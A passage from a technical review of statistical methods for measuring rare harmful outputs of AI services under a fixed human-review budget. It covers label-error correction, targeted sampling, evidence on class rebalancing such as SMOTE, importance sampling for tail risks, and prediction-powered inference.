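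The correction can also give impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. One catalogue had only three labelled examples of items that didn't exist, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

For the example service, the correction needs an impractically precise estimate of f. Suppose f is 0.1% and r is 90%. If the team estimates f at 0.099%, the corrected prevalence is about twice the true value, and if it estimates f at 0.101%, the result is negative. Estimating f with a standard error as small as the prevalence itself would take about 10 million conversations that the team knew to be harmless. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, and in the example f is 99% of the measured prevalence.

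The correction fails altogether when a labeller can't distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, because r − f is then zero. The gate in the coffee-ordering system, for example, never flags anything, and Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the defect rate from such a check.

Values of r and f measured on one AI model may also be wrong for the next. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the same judge's r − f on biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In simulations with differences of this size, comparisons between two models were less accurate when they used one set of error rates for both than when they used no correction. PPI++, which combines human and model labels, performed better, but it needs human labels for each model.

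At the example service, if a new model's style raised the labeller's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11% and the team kept using the old figure, harm would appear to have increased twelvefold.

### Targeted sampling with imperfect reviewers

Leipus (2026) tested targeted sampling and label correction together in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, a master's thesis from Vilnius University. The thesis simulated a marketplace with a million listings, of which between 0.1% and 5% were counterfeit. A classifier flagged 85% of the counterfeits and 10% of the genuine listings. Human moderators recognised 90% of the counterfeits they reviewed and misjudged 5% of the genuine listings. The simplest designs reviewed a random 5% or 10% of all listings. The targeted designs reviewed between 60% and 95% of flagged listings and 5% or 20% of the rest, and the estimator corrected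 for both the unequal sampling and the moderators' mistakes.

The thesis's summary warns that targeted sampling may introduce considerable bias, but the results show very little bias. At a prevalence of 0.5%, nearly all of the error was random variation. The theory predicts this, because the estimator used the exact sampling probabilities and moderator error rates that generated the data. A real service would know its sampling probabilities but could only estimate its moderators' error rates.

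The targeted designs were more precise than a 5% random sample, but only one was more precise than a 10% random sample. Even this comparison favors targeting, because the targeted designs reviewed more listings. At a prevalence of 0.5%, they reviewed between 11% and 28% of all listings, and the one that was more precise than the 10% sample reviewed 28%. For the same number of reviews, targeting seems to have made the estimates worse.

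This happens because of the moderators' false positives. Neyman allocation gives more reviews to groups that are larger or whose labels vary more. When moderators misjudge 5% of genuine listings, labels vary almost as much among unflagged listings as among flagged ones, so most of the reviews should go to the unflagged listings because there are more of them. The effect is even stronger in the running example. If reviewers misjudge 1% of harmless conversations, Neyman allocation would send practically all 500 reviews to the unflagged band, which is almost the same as simple random sampling.

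Leipus also found that the label correction contributed more to the variance than either the sampling or the classifier, and that more accurate moderators reduced the variance at every prevalence tested.

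## Benchmark and clinical studies of rebalancing

A classifier that ranks harmful cases near the top makes harm easier to find and to measure. In theory, rebalancing raises the scores of rare cases but does little to improve their ranking. Researchers have tested this on public data sets and medical records, and some report large gains while others report none.

### Evidence that rebalancing helps

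Kovács (2019), whose results Intharah and colleagues summarise, ran the largest experiment on oversampling. It tested 85 methods on 104 data sets with four kinds of classifier: nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a simple neural network. Averaged over the data sets, SMOTE gave better results than no oversampling for every classifier and on every measure. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for the support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree.

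ROC area doesn't depend on the threshold, so the support vector machine must have ranked cases better on average. The tree's gain is harder to interpret because a fully grown tree gives almost every case a score of 0 or 1. Its ROC area is therefore roughly the average of its recall and the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. Making the tree flag more cases can raise that average, much as lowering a threshold would.

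Kovács compared averages, so a few data sets with large gains could account for much of the difference. The benchmark also left out class weighting, tuned thresholds and the strongest methods for tabular data. For each classifier, the best of the more elaborate oversamplers beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009.

Some medical researchers also report gains. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)* (2023) predicted which urology patients would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The researchers trained several algorithms on the original data and on six resampled versions. Resampling raised recall for every algorithm and raised ROC area and precision for most, with ROC areas ranging from 0.74 to 0.93 and precision from 35% to 86%. The resampled models overestimated risk, but the researchers argue that these models could still be useful when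 staff only need to tell low-risk patients from high-risk ones. Review queues are similar, because they mostly depend on putting cases in the right order.

The gain in precision is convincing only if patients in the test set returned to hospital at the natural rate. In *Evaluating machine learning algorithms to Predict 30-day Unplanned REadmission (PURE)*, another study of urology patients, 10% returned. At that rate, a model with a precision of 35% has a recall about 4.8 times its false positive rate. With the same ratio, its precision would be 83% on a test set in which half the patients had returned. A change in the share of patients who returned can't explain a higher ROC area, but test data leaking into the training set can.

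### Strong classifiers and rarer events

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), also summarised by Intharah and colleagues, found that balancing improved the predictions of weak classifiers but not those of the strongest classifiers for tabular data. They note that earlier studies found a benefit because they focused on settings where balancing helps.

Sakho and colleagues compared rebalancing methods on 13 data sets, using random forests scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. Not rebalancing was best on 11 of them. They then made 18 harder data sets by discarding rare cases until the rare class made up 20%, 10% or 1% of the data. On six of the 31 data sets, at least one rebalancing method beat not rebalancing by more than a standard deviation. The table gives the precision-recall areas for the four of those six in which the rare class made up 1% or less of the data.

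| Data set | Rare class | No rebalancing | Class weights | Undersampling | SMOTE | Gaussian variant of SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.2% | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.751 | 0.773 | 0.747 |
| Abalone | 1% | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Phoneme | 1% | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.086 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
| California | 1% | 0.298 | 0.283 | 0.207 | 0.242 | 0.322 |

Sakho and colleagues' Gaussian variant draws new points from a Gaussian distribution around a rare case and its neighbours instead of from a line between two cases. It clearly outperformed no rebalancing on the phoneme data, which is some of the best evidence that synthetic examples can improve the top of a ranking when events are rare.

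The evidence is still thin. These four data sets are the ones where some strategy beat no rebalancing, and with 11 strategies competing against it, one will sometimes win by luck. Even on these data sets, plain SMOTE did worse than no rebalancing on three of the four. The researchers randomly discarded all but about 40 of the rare cases in the phoneme data, and they did this only once, so another random selection might have given a different winner. Undersampling more than halved the area under the precision-recall curve on that data set, as one would expect when a classifier has fewer than 100 examples to learn from.

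### Why G-mean favours rebalancing

In their own benchmark, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling for six kinds of classifier on each of 106 two-class data sets, making 636 comparisons. SMOTE could not run on four more data sets because their training sets held five or fewer rare cases, and its default setting needs five rare neighbours for each rare case.

| Measure | What it depends on | Comparisons SMOTE won |
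|---|---|---|
| G-mean | Ranking and threshold | 83.5% |
| F1 | Ranking, threshold and prevalence | 61.8% |
| ROC area | Ranking of all cases | 49.7% |
| Precision-recall area | Ranking, mainly near the top | 34.3% |

SMOTE looks excellent on the first measure and slightly harmful on the last. G-mean is the geometric mean of recall and the share of harmless cases that the classifier leaves alone:

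G-mean = √(R × (1 − F))

Most studies calculate G-mean with a cut-off of 50%. With calibrated scores, the example service's 500 riskiest conversations have an average probability of 8%, so a 50% cut-off flags few or none of them, and G-mean is close to zero. After full balancing, the same cut-off flags every conversation with above-average risk, so G-mean rises sharply. Lowering the cut-off on the original scores to 0.001% would flag the same conversations.

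Intharah and colleagues describe a simple case in which the scores in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. Training on balanced data then puts the cut-off exactly where G-mean is highest.

A classifier can have a high G-mean and still be bad for a review team. The example classifier, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, has a G-mean of 0.948. If a lower threshold raised recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 5%, G-mean would rise only to 0.950, but flags would rise from about 10,000 a day to 500,000 and precision would fall from 0.9% to 0.02%.

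If SMOTE mostly moves the threshold, a team should get the same benefit by moving the threshold directly. Intharah and colleagues tested this by choosing the threshold with the highest G-mean on the training data, without resampling. This beat SMOTE's G-mean by a median of 0.039 with random forests and 0.040 with gradient boosting, which combines many small trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. The comparison favours the tuned threshold, because the researchers chose it for this measure and left SMOTE's at 50%. But tuning a threshold is easy and doesn't distort the probabilities. SMOTE worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, in 470 of the 636 comparisons.

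For the ranking itself, the differences were small. Random forests trained without resampling had a precision-recall area 0.006 higher than those trained with SMOTE, or 0.012 higher when the researchers also tuned the forests. With gradient boosting, the median difference was zero, but a median can hide gains and losses. In a second test on 42 tasks, SMOTE raised gradient boosting's precision-recall area by more than 0.01 in 10 of 30 groups of related data sets and lowered it by more than 0.01 in five.

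SMOTE did worst with TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. It lowered TabPFN's area under the precision-recall curve by a median of 0.032 across 38 tasks. Without resampling, TabPFN ranked cases better than random forests or gradient boosting. Of the classifiers in the benchmark, TabPFN is the most like a modern language model, because most of its learning happens before it sees the team's data.

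### Comparisons by the inventors of new methods

Much of the published support for oversampling comes from people who invented a new version of it. In the papers that Intharah and colleagues audited, new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner, and 68 of 69 papers proposing a method reported it as the best overall. The exception was a preprint by Yadav and Vijay (2025), who registered their protocol in advance and found their oversampler no better than class weighting, copying rare cases or doing nothing.

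That preprint was also the only one of the 71 empirical studies to include ordinary class weighting as a competitor, and three studies included a moved threshold. The share of studies that compared their method with no resampling fell from 86% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. A new method can therefore beat every competitor in its paper without beating the simplest alternatives.

In 35 of the 71 studies, the researchers chose their method's settings, or how much to resample, after looking at results on the evaluation data. One study compared the best of 294 configurations of its own method with the best of two for SMOTE. If the methods were equally good and each configuration's score varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 294 would beat the best of two by about 0.023 on average. Real configurations resemble each other, so the advantage would be smaller,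 but it matters because 17 of the 23 papers with comparable figures reported a typical difference from SMOTE of no more than 0.03.

Intharah and colleagues reran nine of the simpler variants under one protocol. With either strong classifier, each variant's median difference from SMOTE was at most 0.002 in both ROC area and precision-recall area. They could not reproduce the gains reported for two of the variants, and they reproduced those reported for a third variant only by choosing its settings on the test data.

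### Leakage from resampling before the split

To test a classifier, a team trains it on part of the data and holds back the rest. If the team resamples before splitting the data, information about the test cases leaks into the training set.

Suppose a team has 20 harmful conversations, makes 50 copies of each, and then sets aside a random fifth of all its data for testing. On average, each harmful conversation has 10 copies in the test set and 40 in the training set. A classifier that only memorised the 20 conversations would catch every harmful test case but might never catch a new harmful conversation. Applying SMOTE before the split causes a milder version of the same problem.

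Undersampling before the split doesn't create copies, but like the other methods it leaves harm far too common in the test set, which inflates precision.

Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem and examined the full text of 110 of them. In 46, the researchers had resampled the whole data set before splitting it, and in another 23 they did not say whether they had. After weighting the sample by period, Intharah and colleagues estimate that researchers make this mistake in 37% of such applications, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. They also found that 46 of the 110 papers reported results on resampled test data. Only two papers reported the area under the precision-recall curve, and only two checked calibration.

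Oversampling before splitting the data can greatly inflate a model's scores. Vandewiele and colleagues (2021), whose work the survey describes, found more than 20 studies that reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth. The scores fell sharply once the data were split before oversampling. The *PURE* study avoided this mistake by setting aside 30% of its patients first and resampling only the rest.

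A review team can have the same problem without resampling. If one user sends the same scam 50 times, a random split will probably put copies in both the training and test sets. Splitting by account, or training on earlier conversations and testing on later ones, makes this less likely.

### Clinical studies of calibration

Doctors often act on the predicted probability itself, so medical researchers have looked closely at what rebalancing does to it. The debate began with *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022), a study of predicting which ovarian tumours were malignant. Of the 3,369 premenopausal women in the data, about 20% had a malignant tumour. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to the original training data and to data balanced by undersampling, copying malignant cases or SMOTE.

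Every model had an ROC area of about 0.79 or 0.80. The original models' predicted risks were about right on average, but the resampled models overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5. The odds formula for balanced data predicts a factor of 4.2, the ratio of benign to malignant tumours in the training set. At that factor, a woman whose true risk was 20% would get a score of about 51%.

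With a 50% cut-off, the original model detected only about 30% of the cancers. Moving the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave much the same recall and false positive rate as resampling. Resampling also distorted the probabilities so much that, if doctors had treated every woman with a score above 30% as high-risk, using the resampled models would have been worse than treating no one as high-risk, by the study's measure of benefits and harms.

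Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated 24 settings, with 2,000 runs in each. They measured the calibration intercept, which is the average correction that the predicted log-odds need. It is zero when a model's predicted risks are right on average. The results again fit the formula.

| Share of patients with the event | Intercept the formula predicts | Median intercept after resampling |
|---|---|---|
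| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

Adjusting the intercept after rebalancing nearly always corrected the average predicted risk, but it could not replace the data that undersampling had thrown away. With 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, undersampling left about 50 patients, and ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors failed. Resampling did not systematically improve ROC area in any setting. However, the simulated data came from a logistic model, so the regression already had the right form and rebalancing had little to improve.

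In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested more flexible methods, including support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. They simulated 18 settings in which 50%, 20% or 2% of patients had the event. In the journal version (2025), they conclude that models without correction were calibrated as well as or better than corrected models in every setting.

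The detailed results are more mixed. When 2% of patients had the event, every correction improved the ranking for support vector machines and random forests but worsened it for XGBoost. Undersampling also made the predicted risks from support vector machines and random forests less extreme, and after recalibration they were sometimes more accurate than those from uncorrected models. Recalibration looks slightly better here than it would in practice, because Carriero and colleagues fitted it to the same patients they used to test it.

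*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test on real patients. It used ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes as rare as 1.9%. The researchers invited the original developers of several models to retrain them with only the class balance changed. For each of 15 models, they compared three resampling methods with the original training data, making 45 comparisons. To two decimal places, resampling lowered the area under the precision-recall curve in 35 of them, left it unchanged in 10, and never raised it.

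The largest data set had 3.66 million blood glucose measurements from intensive care, of which 1.85% were dangerously low. The researchers trained a random forest to predict the low ones.

| Training data | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Copied rare cases | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| Undersampled | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.118 |
| SMOTE | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.020 |

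Undersampling gave the best ROC area but worse results near the top of the ranking. Its probabilities were also useless without correction, with a Brier score of 0.118. Giving every measurement the average risk of 1.85% would have produced a far better score of 0.018. The forest trained without rebalancing was badly calibrated too, so leaving the data unchanged doesn't guarantee usable probabilities.

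SMOTE reduced performance most in a model for undiagnosed diabetes built with AutoGluon, a program that trains many models and combines the ones that do best on held-out training data. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.84 to 0.73, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Leakage within the training set might explain this. If AutoGluon's held-out data contained synthetic cases derived from the cases it trained on, it would have favoured models that memorise. Undersampling creates no synthetic cases, and the undersampled AutoGluon model ranked patients as well as the original.

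Other medical studies mostly agree about calibration. Intharah and colleagues found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Oversampling worsened calibration in nine, did no harm in four and had mixed results in one.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of classifier. Rebalancing helped support vector machines in both Kovács's benchmark and Carriero and colleagues' simulations, so this benefit is probably real. It helped gradient boosting little or not at all in the Intharah benchmark and made it worse in Carriero and colleagues' simulations.

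Random forests gave mixed results, perhaps because of how they score unlikely cases. When events are rare, many cases may get a score of zero from every tree, which leaves them tied. Undersampling can break these ties and raise ROC area, as it did for the glucose measurements. But breaking them doesn't improve the ranking at the top of the list, and the precision-recall area for glucose fell.

The choice of measure explains more of the disagreement between studies. Studies that report recall or G-mean at a 50% cut-off nearly always find that rebalancing helps, while those that report calibration usually find that it does harm. Neither result shows whether rebalancing would improve a review queue. The area under the precision-recall curve comes closest to measuring that, and it mostly shows no gain or a small loss with strong classifiers. The exceptions are a few data sets with very few rare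 cases, such as the phoneme data.

The measured benefit of rebalancing also depends on the baseline. Rebalancing seems to help a great deal when compared with an unmodified classifier at a 50% cut-off, because that classifier flags almost nothing. Most of the benefit disappears when the same classifier is given a sensible threshold. The example service already reviews its highest-scoring cases first, so it would not gain from a better default cut-off.

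### From small tables to rare conversations

These experiments used events far more common than harm at the example service. The rarest real events were the card frauds, at 0.2%, 200 times the example's prevalence. The most unbalanced of the 42 tasks in Intharah and colleagues' second test had 971 common cases for every rare one, compared with 99,999 at the service. The odds formula predicts how much worse calibration would be at one in 100,000, but the effect on ranking is harder to predict.

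The number of rare examples may matter more than their share of the data, and the benchmarks are more realistic in that respect. Intharah and colleagues found fewer than ten rare examples per feature in two thirds of 238 tasks from the SMOTE literature. A team with 100 known harmful conversations and thousands of features has far fewer than one per feature. In five data sets with at least 100 features, SMOTE improved G-mean in 24 of 30 comparisons but improved the area under the precision-recall curve in only 9.

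The benchmarks also used tabular data, and Intharah and colleagues limit their advice against SMOTE to such data. Work on image recognition gives some reason to think a neural network might behave differently. Kang and colleagues (2020), cited in the survey, got good results by learning features from data in its natural proportions and then retraining only the final classifier on balanced data. A probe on a language model resembles that final classifier. But image researchers usually want to recognise every category equally well, and that goal is closer to a high G-mean than to a good top 500.

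Most of the clinical tests also used equal numbers of events and non-events. Andersen and colleagues suggest that a milder ratio, such as one event to four non-events, might distort probabilities less. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of keeping 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one to save computing time.

A service can run a more relevant test on its own traffic. It can train one classifier with rebalancing and one without, add 100 held-out harmful conversations to a later day's traffic, and count how many of them each classifier ranks in its top 500. Small differences will be hard to detect. For example, if the classifiers were equally good and 15 of the conversations made only one classifier's top 500, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would happen about 30% of the time.

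## Experiments on language-model outputs with a fixed review budget

Several experiments from 2026 use language-model outputs to test ways of allocating a fixed budget. The budget limits human review in some experiments and the computing time for generating more responses in others. The studies of rebalancing, by contrast, compared classifiers without limiting how many cases anyone could review. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) explains that this limit matters because the area under the ROC curve gives performance at an 80% review budget as much weight as performance at a 5% budget.

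### Ranking by what a review can change

A reviewer who spots a wrong answer can't always correct it. Park and colleagues therefore rank answers by

review value = r × c × h / q

where r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it, h is its impact and q is the cost of the review.

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. The researchers had made half of the answers wrong, for example by changing a number or overstating the scope of a finding. The budget was 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers. One measure of exposure is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. The other also counts reviewed answers that the available evidence gives no definite way to correct.

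| Ranking | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Risk alone | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |

The near-tie in the middle column is weak evidence that the two rankings perform similarly. There were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, so at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed, and both rankings used almost all their reviews on wrong answers. But ranking by review value selected about 102 correctable answers, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk alone.

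This gain depends on values of c that the researchers set by hand for each type of error, such as 1 for a changed number and 0.09 for an overstated scope. Fixed rules rather than human reviewers then decided which answers were correctable, and these rules also depended heavily on the type of error. They counted every changed number as correctable and no overstated scope, so c was already a good predictor of the outcome. When the researchers raised both of the ratings that make up c by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, and 88.8% of wrong answers were left uncorrected. But with random changes of up to 0.3, ranking by review value still came out ahead in 84% of trials.

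Ranking by review value also left more severe errors unreviewed. Weighted by severity, 67% of the wrongness remained, compared with 55% when ranking by risk alone. A review team could make the same mistake by spending its day on easily removed spam and leaving a serious attack unreviewed.

Wrong answers were not rare in these experiments, even when the researchers lowered their share to 5%. At that share, both rankings left about 16% of wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by review value left 55% uncorrected, compared with 63% for ranking by risk alone. The review budget was four times the number of wrong answers. The example service can review 500 conversations, five times its 100 harmful ones, but it has to choose them from 10 million.

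Deployment data could replace the hand-set values. For each harmful conversation they recognised, reviewers could note whether they could still prevent any of the harm. The example service would collect about 220 of these notes a week from its top score band.

### Choosing prompts to test again

Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets five safe responses may get a harmful one on the sixth try. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tests whether the results of a few tries can show which prompts are worth trying more times.

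The researchers gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model answered every prompt five times, and another language model judged the answers. The researchers trained a classifier on these results and used it to rank the prompts that had produced no failures. To check the ranking, they generated a separate set of 150 answers to every prompt.

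Qwen's rate of unsafe answers was 7.5% in both rounds, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the overall rate but missed about half of the prompts that could fail. Among prompts with no failures in the first round, 16.0% failed in the second with Qwen and 3.8% with Gemma. The table shows how many of these hidden failures each ranking put in its top 10%, compared with random selection.

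| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest prompt first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Similarity to the five nearest failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.54 | 1.87 |

Looking for prompts similar to known failures worked nearly as well as the best classifier. Even that classifier left about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's outside the top 10%.

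Unsafe answers were only moderately rare in these experiments. Gemma's rate was 0.63% on prompts chosen to test safety. The researchers also tested 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, with an added safety instruction. By one measure, only two of these prompts had hidden failures, and one of the two was among the 31 prompts selected by the ranking. A random selection of 31 would include at least one of them about 19% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the ranking works better than chance.

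The judge's mistakes matter more as the number of answers per prompt grows. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 at random, about 14% of completely safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 tries. That is more than three times Gemma's rate of hidden failures, so the judge's false alarms must have been rarer or concentrated on a few prompts.

A service could apply the method to real prompts by replaying some of them and having people read the answers the judge flags. This would show whether failures still cluster around similar prompts when almost all prompts are harmless.

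### Estimating tiny probabilities of harm

Some responses are too rare to appear in 150 tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. When Llama 3.1 8B always generated the most likely next word, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the prompts. After 10,000 random responses to each prompt, 74% of the prompts had produced at least one harmful response.

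Generating 10,000 responses per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful responses. They then adjust the strength of the push, and how much of the original model to mix back in, on a tenth of the prompts. Finally, they generate responses with the unsafe version, have a judge label them, and correct for the fact that harm is now too common:

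estimated probability of harm = (1/k) Σ hᵢ × pᵢ/qᵢ

Here k is the number of responses, hᵢ is 1 if response i is harmful and 0 if not, pᵢ is the probability that the original model writes that response, and qᵢ is the probability that the unsafe version does. Suppose the original model would write a harmful response once in a million tries and the unsafe version once in 1,000. Each time the response appears, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful response. Targeted audits use the same kind of weighting to correct for unequal chances of review.

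The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The comparison offers little support for estimates of smaller probabilities because it left out prompts that produced no harmful response in 10,000 tries. By the rule of three, such a result is compatible with any probability up to 0.03%.

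Small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects on the estimated risk. Phi-4, one of the five models, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to users who ask the same thing differently.

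Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested events as rare as one in a billion. They trained the unsafe version by changing the model's weights, which doesn't require examples of the rare event. For events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small, old model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

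These were rare events, such as the appearance of particular word fragments, that the researchers chose because they could work out reliable reference probabilities. The probability of harm is harder to estimate because a model can cause harm in many ways. If the unsafe version causes harm in only some of these ways, most estimates will be too low, but an occasional response with an enormous weight will make an estimate far too high.

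*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of harmful responses without building an unsafe version of the model. The method pauses the original model partway through its responses and groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to lead to harm. It copies texts in the sparse, risky groups and drops some from the crowded ones, dividing each group's weight among the texts that remain. The total weight of the harmful responses at the end is an unbiased estimate of their probability, even if the grouping is poor. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics that repeatedly alter parts of a text. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, that approach found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000.

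All these methods estimate how often an automated judge or rule will flag a response, so the judge's false positives count as harm. They also take the prompt as given, but much of the harm on a real service depends on who asks for what. Running them on a random sample of real prompts would measure the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which Angell and colleagues call a valuable next step, though a small sample could miss the few prompts that carry any real risk.

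### Correcting a model's labels with a human sample

A language model can label every conversation cheaply, but its mistakes bias the result. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures that bias on a random sample that people also label:

estimated prevalence = model's average label over all cases + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 6% of 100,000 conversations harmful. In a random sample of 1,000, the model labels 60 harmful and human reviewers label 50 harmful. The model's rate in the sample is 1 percentage point too high, so subtracting 1 point from 6% gives an estimate of 5% for all the conversations. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, provided that the human labels are correct. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that survey statisticians had published the same formula by 1976.

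PPI gives poor estimates in the running example. The classifier flags 10,090 conversations a day, and a random sample of 500 usually contains no harmful ones. If the sample also contains no flags, the team estimates that 10,090 conversations are harmful. If it contains one false flag, the estimate is −9,910.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate, which is roughly the model's error rate divided by the number of human reviews when harm is rare and the model labels everything. Without the model, the variance is roughly the prevalence divided by the number of reviews. The example classifier's error rate is 100 times the prevalence, so PPI makes the standard error ten times as large, about 14,100 harmful conversations instead of 1,414. Plain PPI improves on human labels alone only if more than half of the model's flags are correct.

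PPI++ reduces the damage by multiplying the model's labels by a factor λ, which is close to zero when they are uninformative. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many reviews a closely related method can save. If a team would need n* reviews without a model, and the model labels N cases, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number of human reviews still needed:

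n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

ρ² is the squared correlation between the human labels and the predictions based on the model's labels. With ρ² at 0.7 and 2,000 model labels, 65 human reviews can replace 200. Additional model labels help less and less, because the number of human reviews needed, n, never falls below n*(1 − ρ²), where n* is the number needed without model labels.

For rare harm, ρ² is approximately recall multiplied by precision. The table applies this limit to the example classifier.

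| Prevalence | Agreement with correct labels | ρ² | Reviews needed to replace 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.95% | 0.82 | 184 |
| 1% | 99.80% | 0.81 | 191 |
| 0.1% | 99.89% | 0.43 | 574 |
| 0.01% | 99.90% | 0.07 | 926 |
| 0.001% | 99.90% | 0.008 | 992 |

Agreement rises slightly down the table while the savings almost vanish, because nearly all the agreement is about harmless conversations. Broadwater and Broadwater found the same pattern when they compared two automated methods of judging answers. With the safety instruction, the two methods agreed on 98.8% of answers, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.387. The example classifier's kappa is about 0.02.

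Using the calibrated risk of each score band instead of a yes-or-no flag would raise ρ² to about 0.04, which still saves at most 4% of reviews. Using the same scores for Neyman allocation cuts the variance by a factor of more than eight. When harm is rare, a model's scores are therefore more useful for choosing which outputs humans review than for correcting the average of their labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds limits on the judge's error rates to the correction for labelling mistakes. These limits help most when human labels are scarce, but they introduce a small bias. When harm is rare, the method needs the same impractically precise estimate of the false-positive rate as the Rogan-Gladen correction.

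Kim's paper works through formulas but doesn't test them on rare failures. The formulas need a value of ρ² from a pilot study, and ρ² is undefined if the pilot contains no cases of harm. To test the savings, a service would need a sample with enough confirmed cases of harm from every score band, including the lowest.

### Dividing human labels across tasks

A service that tracks many rates at once also has to divide its human labels among them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies this problem using PPI++. The best number of labels for each task is proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the task's importance, A is the variance in its human labels that remains after the model's correction, and c is the cost of a label.

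Because A is unknown at the start, the method estimates it from the labels as they arrive. It assigns each new label to the task where that label should reduce the error most for its cost, with a bonus for tasks that have few labels.

In a test on 68 survey questions, GPT-4.1-mini predicted how more than 2,000 people would answer, and the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 4.5% fewer human labels. The reduction reached 22.7% in simulations where the questions differed more in difficulty. On 21 of the survey questions, the model predicted the same answer for everyone, so its predictions did not help.

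With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to yes-or-no questions. If the first few people happen to give the same answer, the question looks easy, so the method collects fewer labels for it even though its estimate is still wrong.

Rare harm would make this problem much worse. The method starts with three labels per task, and for a harm found in one conversation in 100,000, all three labels will almost certainly be "harmless". Even the easiest survey question had a much higher remaining variance than such a harm would. Its variance was 0.024, about that of a yes-or-no question to which 2.5% of people answer yes.

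An even split can also be a poor choice when failures are common. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, by grouping its answers by confidence and having people check 200 of them. Checking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Checking in proportion to group size reduced this to 2.46, and the ideal Neyman allocation reduced it to 2.41. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so the even split was worse than not grouping the answers.

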